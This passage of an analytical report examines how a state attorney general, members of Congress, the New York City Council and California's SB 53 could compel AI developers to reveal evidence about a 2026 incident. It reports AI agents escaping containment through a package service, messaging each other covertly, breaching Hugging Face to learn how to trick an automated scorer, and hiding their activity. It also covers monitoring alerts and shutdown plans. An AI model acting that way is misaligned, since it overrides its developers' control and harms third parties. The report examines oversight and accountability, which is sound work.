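None of the sixteen requests concerns forecasts of catastrophe. None covers what OpenAI told its customers either, even though Alabama is investigating deceptive trade practices and would eventually have to connect the company's conduct to consumers. By contrast, Healey asked Exxon about its public statements, and the FTC reportedly asked OpenAI for marketing materials. The letter of 3 August included an instruction to preserve records of OpenAI's public statements about the intrusion, but Alabama did not include a matching request in the subpoena. The state may plan to ask about advertising once it knows what happened.

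### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI responded to news of the subpoena by promising a technical report for "relevant government authorities" and the public, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

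OpenAI's report shows that some of its staff noticed warning signs before the intrusion. By 26 May agents in training had exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and saw an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages with others. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and let hacking evaluations resume on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began.

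OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Internal documents could test this claim. The on-call staff's messages from 27 June, and anything the internal team sent to its managers in May, would show who received the warnings. Drafts of OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, would show whether the people who approved it knew about these earlier events. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report contained almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning. Requests 2 and 4 cover both.

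The subpoena also covers more than the independent researchers, METR and Redwood, saw. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings of May and June. Their findings still corrected one claim in the attorneys general's letter, that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting them. Alabama could demand the remaining transcripts, but it would need people able to interpret them.

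In a heading in its report, OpenAI says the guardrails in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe", an assurance much like the one Anthropic had given in July. OpenAI published the report after receiving the subpoena, but the subpoena's instructions require it to keep supplying relevant documents as they appear. Request 2 would therefore cover records of any test behind the claim. It would also cover the exact prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, which Forlini noticed was missing from the report.

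OpenAI probably could not have given a complete answer about other incidents by 14 September because it was still looking for them. It later said it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' misbehaviour and that its review of past activity would take significant time (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026)). The cases included models bypassing access controls and posting unwanted material on other people's websites. Alabama could get the review's findings as they came in.

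### After the deadline

Katherine Robertson, Marshall's chief counsel, signed the subpoena. On 16 September, two days after the deadline, she said on CBS News that the state had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". OpenAI may have sent part of the material, objected to some requests or agreed with the state on a later date; neither side has explained publicly. As of early December, there were no reports of OpenAI challenging the subpoena in court or Alabama suing to enforce it. Recipients routinely negotiate over subpoenas, so the missed deadline is weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding something.

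When OpenAI answers in full, the person who supervised the work must sign an affidavit stating that the search was diligent and complete, that the answers are correct to the signer's best knowledge, and that nobody has concealed or altered any documents. This matters most for the requests that OpenAI must answer in its own words, such as Request 5, under which it must describe every safety measure it had in place for the tests that led to the intrusion. The affidavit does not cover statements OpenAI has made elsewhere.

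Asked in the same interview about technology executives who call for regulation, Robertson said, "In Alabama, we call that CYA," meaning that they were covering themselves against blame. Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, quotes her as saying that such companies probably want a competitive advantage, unless they have lost control of their own AI. OpenAI had already admitted losing control of some agents for several days, so both explanations could be true. Her subpoena would not show which of them explained the executives' calls for regulation. Robertson was the Republican candidate to succeed Marshall and had an obvious interest in looking tough on an unpopular industry, though the intrusion would have justified an inquiry by any attorney general.

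### The names of employees who raised concerns

Request 8 covers all OpenAI staff who have ever raised a complaint or concern about the safety or security of a model test. It is not limited to hacking tests or to 2026. For each person, OpenAI must supply a name, a home or business address, a telephone number and an email address. Because OpenAI employs people to find faults in its models, the list could be very long, and it would include people who filed routine bug reports along with those who pleaded for a dangerous test to be halted.

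The state has a good reason to want some of these names. Someone may have argued on 27 June that the evaluation should stop, and a dated objection would be strong evidence that the company had notice of the danger. Having the objector's name would let investigators contact that person directly instead of relying on witnesses OpenAI selects. A request for documents alone would miss concerns raised only in conversation.

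But OpenAI would have to compile the list itself. Its managers probably know of some complaints already, but the list would show them everyone who had complained, and they would know that a prosecutor might call any of those people. An employee who expects this may keep the next worry private or avoid putting it in writing. Investigators would have less evidence to find, and the company's safety staff would hear about fewer problems.

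The letter of 3 August offers some protection against reprisals, and The Next Web suggests that the two documents work together. If OpenAI dismissed someone on the list, it would struggle to claim that it had not been warned. But the letter's demand does not create a legal right, and it concerns "protected whistleblowing activity" and reports of unlawful or harmful acts. A researcher who told a manager that a test environment looked insecure may have done neither. Laws such as California's rules for AI workers who report catastrophic risks protect some of these employees, but none prevents a colleague from learning who complained.

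Another problem is that the subpoena contains no promise to keep the names secret. Ashley Taylor, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, told the Wall Street Journal that Alabama is likely to share OpenAI's responses with other states (Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*).

Alabama could learn most of what it needs with a narrower request. It could ask for concerns that employees have raised since January 2026 about containing models, with each name replaced by a job title and a code. Investigators could then ask to speak to the few people whose objections mattered, and give other employees a confidential way to come forward.

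### Objections OpenAI could raise

OpenAI's most obvious objection is that the investigation has little to do with Alabama. The Next Web points out that none of the requests mentions the state's consumers or residents, and that Request 10 concerns harm to "any person", anywhere. Exxon made a similar objection in Massachusetts and lost, because it could approve advertising for hundreds of petrol stations there. Alabama can easily show that OpenAI does business in the state, since it sells ChatGPT to people there, but connecting that business to the intrusion is harder. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never meant to release, and the episode did not affect customer data.

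In announcing the subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) said that OpenAI's failures might pose "an ongoing risk of substantial harm to the citizens of the state". *Alabama AG warns Americans' 'worst fears' about AI are true* (Yaffee, 2026) reports Attorney General Marshall's concern that many Alabamians are exposed to data breaches from what he called an AI "lab leak". People in every state are exposed in the same way, so this gives Alabama no particular connection to the case. The state would do better to find residents who subscribed to ChatGPT after reading OpenAI's claims about careful testing, or whose own data the agents mishandled. OpenAI's September disclosures may help it find residents in the second group. The company had found that agents in its research environment sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and it was removing user images posted to hosting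 sites. If any of those images came from an Alabamian, the state would have a local consumer whose data was mishandled.

OpenAI could also object to the breadth of the requests. Those about dissent, other incidents and testing policies have no start date. Request 7 covers "all materials" on the unreleased model. Read literally, that would include nearly everything its developers produced, and perhaps the model's weights. Alabama probably did not have weights in mind, because it wants documents as page images on a CD, DVD or hard drive, a format that suits emails and memos. A judge might well narrow Request 7 and put dates on the others. The requests about July are easier to defend, because OpenAI has publicly admitted the event they concern and outsiders can explain it only in part.

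Privilege will matter most for OpenAI's own review of the incident. Courts have disagreed about such reviews, often because companies organised them differently. After hackers stole its customers' card details in 2013, the retailer Target ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the material from the second. The law firm Clark Hill said it had also run two investigations after it was hacked, but in 2021 a federal court in Washington did not believe it. Clark Hill had shared its consultant's report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the court ordered the firm to hand over the report.

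OpenAI's review looks more like Clark Hill's. OpenAI's report says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped "validate key findings" and suggest changes to its technology and procedures. A company would want that work done even if nobody threatened to sue. OpenAI also chose to publish its findings and gave transcripts to METR and Redwood, so it would struggle to claim that those transcripts are confidential legal communications. It could still withhold its lawyers' advice about liability, and probably their comments on drafts.

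Alabama would still learn something from the documents OpenAI withholds as privileged, because OpenAI must list the date, author, recipients and general subject of each one. If the list included a lawyer's memo about the test environment from 28 June, the state would know that someone had treated the previous day's alert as serious.

OpenAI could also cite trade secrets to ask the state to restrict who sees the material. The files on hacking evaluations may describe working attack methods, which would be dangerous if stolen from a state office. OpenAI could offer to let investigators read the most sensitive records on its own premises, and ask Alabama to agree not to share them with other states unless similar precautions apply.

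### Challenging a state subpoena in federal court

Exxon's defeats suggested that a company should expect to fight a state's demand in that state's courts. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin* has since given some recipients the option of suing in federal court. First Choice is a Christian organisation that opposes abortion and runs pregnancy centres in New Jersey. In 2023 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed it to find out whether it had misled clients and donors, and some of the documents he wanted would have identified donors. First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that people would stop giving if the state might learn their names. The lower courts ruled that it had sued too early, because the subpoena had no force until a state judge ordered compliance.

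In 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that First Choice could sue without waiting for a state judge, because a demand for donors' names can discourage supporters as soon as it arrives. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

OpenAI could try to use the *First Choice* ruling against Request 8, which also demands names. It could also cite *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped the state from obtaining the membership lists of a civil rights organisation whose members had faced dismissal and violence when their membership became known. But the comparison is strained. NAACP members had joined together to advocate a cause and feared the public and the state. OpenAI's employees raised concerns at work, and the party most able to punish them is OpenAI, which makes it an awkward defender of their anonymity. Some employees might have a better claim if they sued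 for themselves. *First Choice* would help little with OpenAI's other objections, since the cost of searching old files and the risk to trade secrets have nothing to do with freedom of speech or association.

### Demands and lawsuits by other states

Most state action against OpenAI concerns ordinary consumer harm. On 12 June, a month before the intrusion, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed the company on behalf of a coalition of states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) puts their number at 42. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, which lists advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, minors, older people and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Particle.news' *Multistate Attorneys General Serve Sweeping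 Subpoena to OpenAI* reports that the coalition also asked how OpenAI handled tips about threats to people. Some of these failures can be deadly for individual users, but they are far from causing mass death.

Florida issued criminal subpoenas in April and filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), their main allegation is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

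Texas, which had signed the August letter, also sued OpenAI in October. Klibanoff (2026) points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the state's attorney general, was running for the US Senate with financial backing from Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI. That is a reason to look closely at which documents Paxton asks for and which he makes public.

Alabama's subpoena is much more relevant to catastrophic risk because it concerns AI agents that escaped their developer's control. The agents did limited damage in July, but records of how hundreds of them found one another, divided up the work and hid their activity would help investigators judge Amodei's forecast about a much larger swarm. The lawsuits over ChatGPT could eventually give states more powerful tools, including questioning executives under oath. But a judge might not allow a state suing over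 advice to teenagers to ask about a hacking test on a prototype that no consumer used.

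## Congressional letters and the New York City Council's subpoena

A congressional committee can demand evidence on almost any subject Congress could legislate on, so it doesn't need to find a misled customer, as the FTC or Alabama would. But in the summer of 2026, the members of Congress pressing OpenAI and Anthropic hardest for their records were in the minority party and could only request them. New York City's council has much less power over AI developers, but it got five of them to testify.

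### The letters of 10 August

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters about the intrusions the companies had disclosed. In one, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to arrange hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The other two, which Greg Casar's office (2026) published the same day, asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to release their logs and answer a list of questions by 24 August.

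Reports disagree about how many people signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, wrote of 51 House Democrats, which is the total number of signatures on the two company letters. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 of them also signed the letter to Anthropic, which had no other signers, so 29 people wrote to the companies. *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), from Greg Casar's office, gives a figure of 28, which leaves out Casar. Nineteen members signed the letter to Johnson.

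Four weeks before Coxon resigned, the lawmakers sent 23 numbered questions to OpenAI and 17 to Anthropic. Most of the questions were about timelines and technical details, and none was about how likely a catastrophe is. In several, however, the lawmakers asked about the basis of an assurance. For instance, they asked each company whether it believed it had found every unauthorised action by the models involved, and on what basis it could say that no similar incident remained undiscovered.

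In Question 22, the lawmakers asked OpenAI about an apparent contradiction. According to them, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, roughly a model's ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. That month it released a model it rated as high risk for cybersecurity. It left out certain safeguards prescribed by its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rulebook, because, it said, the model lacked long-range autonomy. If this account is right, OpenAI relied on the absence of an ability it could not measure well. But the lawmakers asked only what the company was doing now to comply. Asking for the February decision and the evidence behind it would have revealed more.

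The lawmakers drew on Anthropic's own research for question 16 to the company, in the letter that Greg Casar's office released. Anthropic had blamed its three incidents on operational failures, on the grounds that its models believed the internet was simulated. The lawmakers noted that the published evidence for this belief seemed to be the models' written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an Anthropic paper, had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The lawmakers asked whether Anthropic had tested the stated belief in other ways, such as examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the episodes under changed conditions. Anthropic conceded much of the point in September, after experiments of that kind.

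### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI on 31 August. Casar (2026) told OpenAI on 2 September that its reply was insufficient, and he told Anthropic the same in a separate letter. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. The table gives his account of how they handled five of the requests.

| Company | Request | What the reply contained, according to Casar |
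|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release the logs | No logs; OpenAI pointed to published reports, including the study by METR and Redwood Research |
| OpenAI | Say how often models had reached the internet without permission | A footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", without a count |
| OpenAI | Say how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, when, and who decided | No answer |
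| Anthropic | Say whether it had found every incident | No full answer on whether the three known incidents were the only ones, or on which models and period its review covered |
| Anthropic | Say whether it had tested the models' stated belief by other means | A description of follow-up experiments, with little about their results |

Casar listed what the replies left out, but they did contain some information. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for software that would stop a dangerous run without human help. For now, alerts go to staff, who must halt the run if they can't rule out a real problem within half an hour. Anthropic told Casar that its Mythos 5 model had recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but the model "nonetheless convinced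 itself that it was still in a simulation". This was less flattering than the July account, in which the models had simply been mistaken.

Anthropic also repeated to Casar its July assurance that the safeguards on its released products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Two weeks later, Anthropic's own tests showed that the claim was too broad. A committee with subpoena power could have asked on 24 August for the test supporting the claim, and might have learned that Anthropic had not run one yet.

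The question about undiscovered incidents was also a good one, because Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. If it had told Casar in August that there were only three, it would have been wrong. In August, Anthropic noticed the gap in its July review, and internal messages would show whether the people who drafted the reply already knew.

A misleading answer to Casar would probably have carried little legal risk. The federal law against false statements covers congressional investigations only if conducted under the authority of a committee or another official body of Congress, and Casar and his colleagues wrote as individual members. The law would more clearly cover answers to a committee's inquiry, even a voluntary one. House Homeland Security Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* describes a request by the Republican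 Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* called it the only formal request at that point with a committee behind it.

### How a committee compels an answer

Johnson could not have subpoenaed Altman on his own. As Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* explains, that power belongs to committees. House rules let any committee or subcommittee issue a subpoena by majority vote, and most House committees let the chair issue one alone. Senate committees can also issue subpoenas, but many require either a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. The majority party holds the chairs and most of the seats, so minority members can seldom get a subpoena without help from majority members.

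A committee's staff normally write to a company first and negotiate over what it will provide. If that fails, the chair signs a subpoena that lists the documents or names the witness and sets a date for compliance. The company may object, but the committee itself rules on the objection. If the company still refuses, the committee can vote to recommend contempt, and the full House or Senate then decides what to do.

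The chamber can refer the case to the Justice Department, since contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by one to twelve months in jail. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. President Biden's Justice Department chose to prosecute him, but the department can decline to prosecute when it disagrees with Congress. Each chamber can also arrest a defiant witness itself, but neither has done so since 1935.

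A civil lawsuit depends less on the president. A federal statute lets the Senate ask a court in Washington to order a private company to comply with a subpoena. The House has no such statute, but it can authorise a lawsuit by vote. The Senate used its statute against a technology company, the classified advertising website Backpage. In October 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed documents on how Backpage screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, refused on First Amendment grounds. The Senate voted 96–0 to sue, and a judge ordered him to comply in August 2016.

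In January 2017 the subcommittee reported that Backpage had been deleting words that suggested child prostitution and then publishing the edited advertisements, while telling the public that its screening was a leading effort against abuse. The documents therefore contradicted the company's public assurance about safety. The report came 15 months after the subpoena, even with a unanimous Senate.

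### The limits on what Congress may ask

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court explained in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) why Congress may conduct them. The Senate was investigating why Harry Daugherty, a former attorney general, had failed to prosecute corruption, and it had his brother Mally, a banker, arrested for refusing to testify. The Court sided with the Senate. It called the power of inquiry "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function", because legislators cannot write sensible laws about conditions they do not understand. It would presume a legislative purpose as long as Congress could legislate on the subject.

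*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to compel testimony. John Watkins, a union organiser, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about himself and about people he believed were still Communists, but refused to name people who had left the movement. The Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating, so he could not judge whether the questions were relevant. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that there is "no congressional power to expose for the sake of exposure".

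*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) arose after three House committees subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Supreme Court told judges to examine such subpoenas closely, asking among other things whether Congress needed the president's papers and whether the request was broader than necessary. OpenAI could not rely on this stricter test for its own files, because the test protects the presidency from a rival branch of government. But the Court also restated rules that protect everyone, including that Congress may not use a subpoena to enforce the law, which is a job for prosecutors and courts.

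An inquiry into extinction warnings could easily meet these conditions. In a CFO Dive report, one lawmaker ties hearings directly to a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to shut down a model. To decide when to grant that power, Congress would reasonably want to know how likely developers think they are to lose control of a model, how they reached their estimates, and how fast they could stop it. A committee would not have to suspect that anyone had lied or show that the bill was likely to pass, so it is in a better legal position than the FTC to demand the basis for a forecast such as Hubinger's.

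A committee that announced it would prove Amodei had invented the danger to sell shares would come closer to the limit set in *Watkins*, though courts rarely overturn an inquiry because of its members' motives if it also serves a legislative purpose. Asking Anthropic's safety staff for their risk estimates would help Congress legislate, but a question about which colleagues shared their beliefs would resemble those Watkins refused to answer.

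A developer would also find it harder to challenge a committee's subpoena than an agency's demand. Media Matters was able to sue the FTC over its demand, but in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause prevents judges from blocking a congressional subpoena that serves a legitimate legislative purpose. A developer that thought a committee was punishing it for its opinions would usually have to refuse to comply, then raise the First Amendment when the committee tried to enforce the subpoena.

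### The effect of the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will chair the committees from January 2027. They could then subpoena OpenAI for answers to the questions it left unanswered in August. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee (Greg Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Ramirez, who co-led the letter to Johnson, is the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee (Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). The senior member often becomes chair when a party wins control, though the party will assign the posts afresh.

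Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' behaviour (Blumenthal, 2026). He is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that investigated Backpage. If he became its chair, he could demand the contracts that set out what METR and Redwood were allowed to see.

The August letter to Johnson gives some idea of what a Democratic House might do first. Its signatories wanted the chief executives to testify in open hearings, along with independent experts. *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, a coalition letter from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, also calls for a congressional investigation. A new chair could save time by asking the FTC for whatever OpenAI and Anthropic have already given it, because the agency cannot refuse a committee on grounds of confidentiality.

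Trump will still control the Justice Department, so a Democratic committee could not count on a prosecution if an AI company defied a subpoena. Suing would be slower, and the company would benefit from delay because House subpoenas expire when a Congress ends, in this case in January 2029. But a developer that sells to the public and wants favourable laws may cooperate to avoid being seen defying a committee.

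### The New York City Council's hearing

The New York City Charter lets the city council investigate matters relating to the city's affairs or its own powers, question witnesses under oath and require documents. If a witness doesn't appear, the council can ask a state judge to order the witness to do so. That order is a greater threat than the penalty for ignoring the subpoena itself, which state law sets at only $50 plus any damages.

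Julie Menin, the council's speaker, wrote to the heads of five AI companies in mid-September. According to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026), Meta agreed to take part, while Google and Anthropic declined by the 25 September deadline. Menin then authorised subpoenas for every company except Meta, to be served on the morning of Monday 28 September. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear, and Anthropic agreed late that night. Only SpaceXAI, formed when Elon Musk's SpaceX merged with xAI, had not answered, and Menin subpoenaed it.

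All 51 council members could take part in the hearing on 5 October, which also covered ten bills. One would bar companies from selling an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it. Those bills gave the council a local reason to ask about catastrophic risk. A company could still have argued that human extinction is not a municipal matter, but none made that argument in court.

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to testify. OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff. Coxon came voluntarily, while two other former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

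The former employees were much more willing to make forecasts. Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Kokotajlo gave reasons for concern that are easier to check. He said that the companies were bad at detecting misaligned models and getting worse at it, and that their fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later".

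Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know" and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best". Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not have a precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*.

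Menin had a point, since executives at some of these companies discuss such numbers freely in interviews. But "I don't know" may have been the most accurate answer available. Dwyer then said, more usefully, that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that it could keep them under human control. An investigator can check a company's conduct against that standard by asking for the written case for the prototype that broke into Hugging Face and the date of that document.

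SpaceXAI missed the hearing. It agreed to testify after the council said it would go to court, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) confirms that it testified on 16 October. The subpoena had allowed the company to send any representative instead of Musk, and it sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs.

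BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* describes testimony the same day from Devin Kim, who says the company fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Kim said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid swore that she knew nothing of his dismissal or his allegations. Menin said that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how this was possible if the company had strict controls. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into it. The image had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but Menin had tested the company's assurance by using the product, which gave her better evidence than anything the witness said. The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026) reports that the technology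 committee planned to send follow-up letters.

### Sworn testimony and documents

Under New York law, a witness who knowingly lies under oath about something material can go to prison for up to seven years. This makes sworn testimony valuable for claims of fact. Investigators could check Kim's figure of three employees in 200 against staffing records. Turner told the council that he had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed terms for a contract with the Pentagon, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Emails could confirm both claims.

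The oath adds much less to a forecast. Someone who swears that the chance of an AI takeover is one in three commits perjury only if they do not believe it, and to prove that, a prosecutor would need something like a private message giving a very different number. Coxon and Turner could both sincerely believe their different estimates, and both could be wrong.

In the best-known example of sworn opinion, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee in April 1994 that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were reporting on leaked internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, whose general counsel had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. The executives had sworn only to what they believed, which made perjury difficult to prove, and the Justice Department never charged them with it. The leaked papers showed far more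 about what the industry had known than the sworn testimony did.

A careful witness can also mislead without lying. A lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had once had one, and did not mention his own. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and said the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. By that standard, a witness who says he has no risk framework "in front of" him has not denied that his company has one.

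A company can limit what testimony reveals by sending a witness who knows little, whether or not SpaceXAI intended this. In a federal lawsuit, a company that sends a representative to testify on listed topics must first brief that person on what it knows about them. No such rule applied to the council's subpoena. A committee can avoid the problem by naming the witness it wants, such as the person on call at OpenAI on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning.

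People write most documents before an investigation begins, so they can't tailor them to the investigators' questions. But documents leave out anything people discussed only aloud, and investigators may not be able to tell from a memo alone what its author meant. Investigators do best when they read the documents first and then question the author.

Public hearings are poorly suited to that kind of questioning. A House member usually gets five minutes with a witness, and a sharp exchange that spreads online may do more for the member's career than patient questions about test logs. Witnesses also use up the time by describing their commitment to safety. House committees can instead have their lawyers question a witness in private for most of a day, then publish the transcript. A lawyer could ask the person who approved OpenAI's February decision about long-range autonomy what tests they had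 seen.

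## California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

California has a law specifically about dangerous AI, while the FTC, Alabama and Congress have had to ask their questions about it under powers that legislators created for other purposes. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the act concerns reports that developers must publish or send to the state, but one short provision forbids them to mislead people about catastrophic risk.

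### Who and what the act covers

The act applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the enacted text, which defines a catastrophic risk in numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

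- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Human extinction would easily exceed the threshold, as would the attack Amodei fears, in which a swarm of agents causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The known intrusions of summer 2026 were far below it.

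The computing threshold is hard for outsiders to check because developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model. It may also exclude dangerous models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, acknowledged that developers may need less computing to build a dangerous model as training becomes more efficient. A misleading statement about a model below the threshold would not violate the ban. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them.

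### What developers must report

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as voluntary promises. A company may still change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state sets no standard for the tests, so a company can comply by honestly describing poor ones.

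Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. An investigator therefore knows which document to ask for and can expect the company to still have it.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. These summaries could be very useful, since the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype. If a company told the state that it was worried about a prototype while telling the public that its risks were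 under control, comparing the two statements would be a good test of its sincerity. But the provision that lets the office pass incident reports to other officials does not mention these summaries, and a company only has to summarise assessments it has made.

Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. The ban on misleading statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

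California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can already issue investigative subpoenas under general state law on matters within his authority. SB 53 creates no new subpoena power, but it brings catastrophic risk within that authority. Unlike the FTC, he would not have to connect a warning about AI to something consumers buy, because SB 53 regulates statements about catastrophic risk.

### The ban and its exception

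Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

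The attorney general has to show that a statement was false or misleading. The exception applies only if the statement was both made in good faith, which depends on whether the speaker believed it, and reasonable, which depends largely on the evidence the speaker had. An executive who sincerely gives a false assurance with no evidence for it can therefore still put the company in breach. A statement that is accurate and not misleading does not breach the provision, even if the executive who made it did not believe it. The FTC can act against a claim that lacked a reasonable basis without proving the claim false, so its task is easier in that respect.

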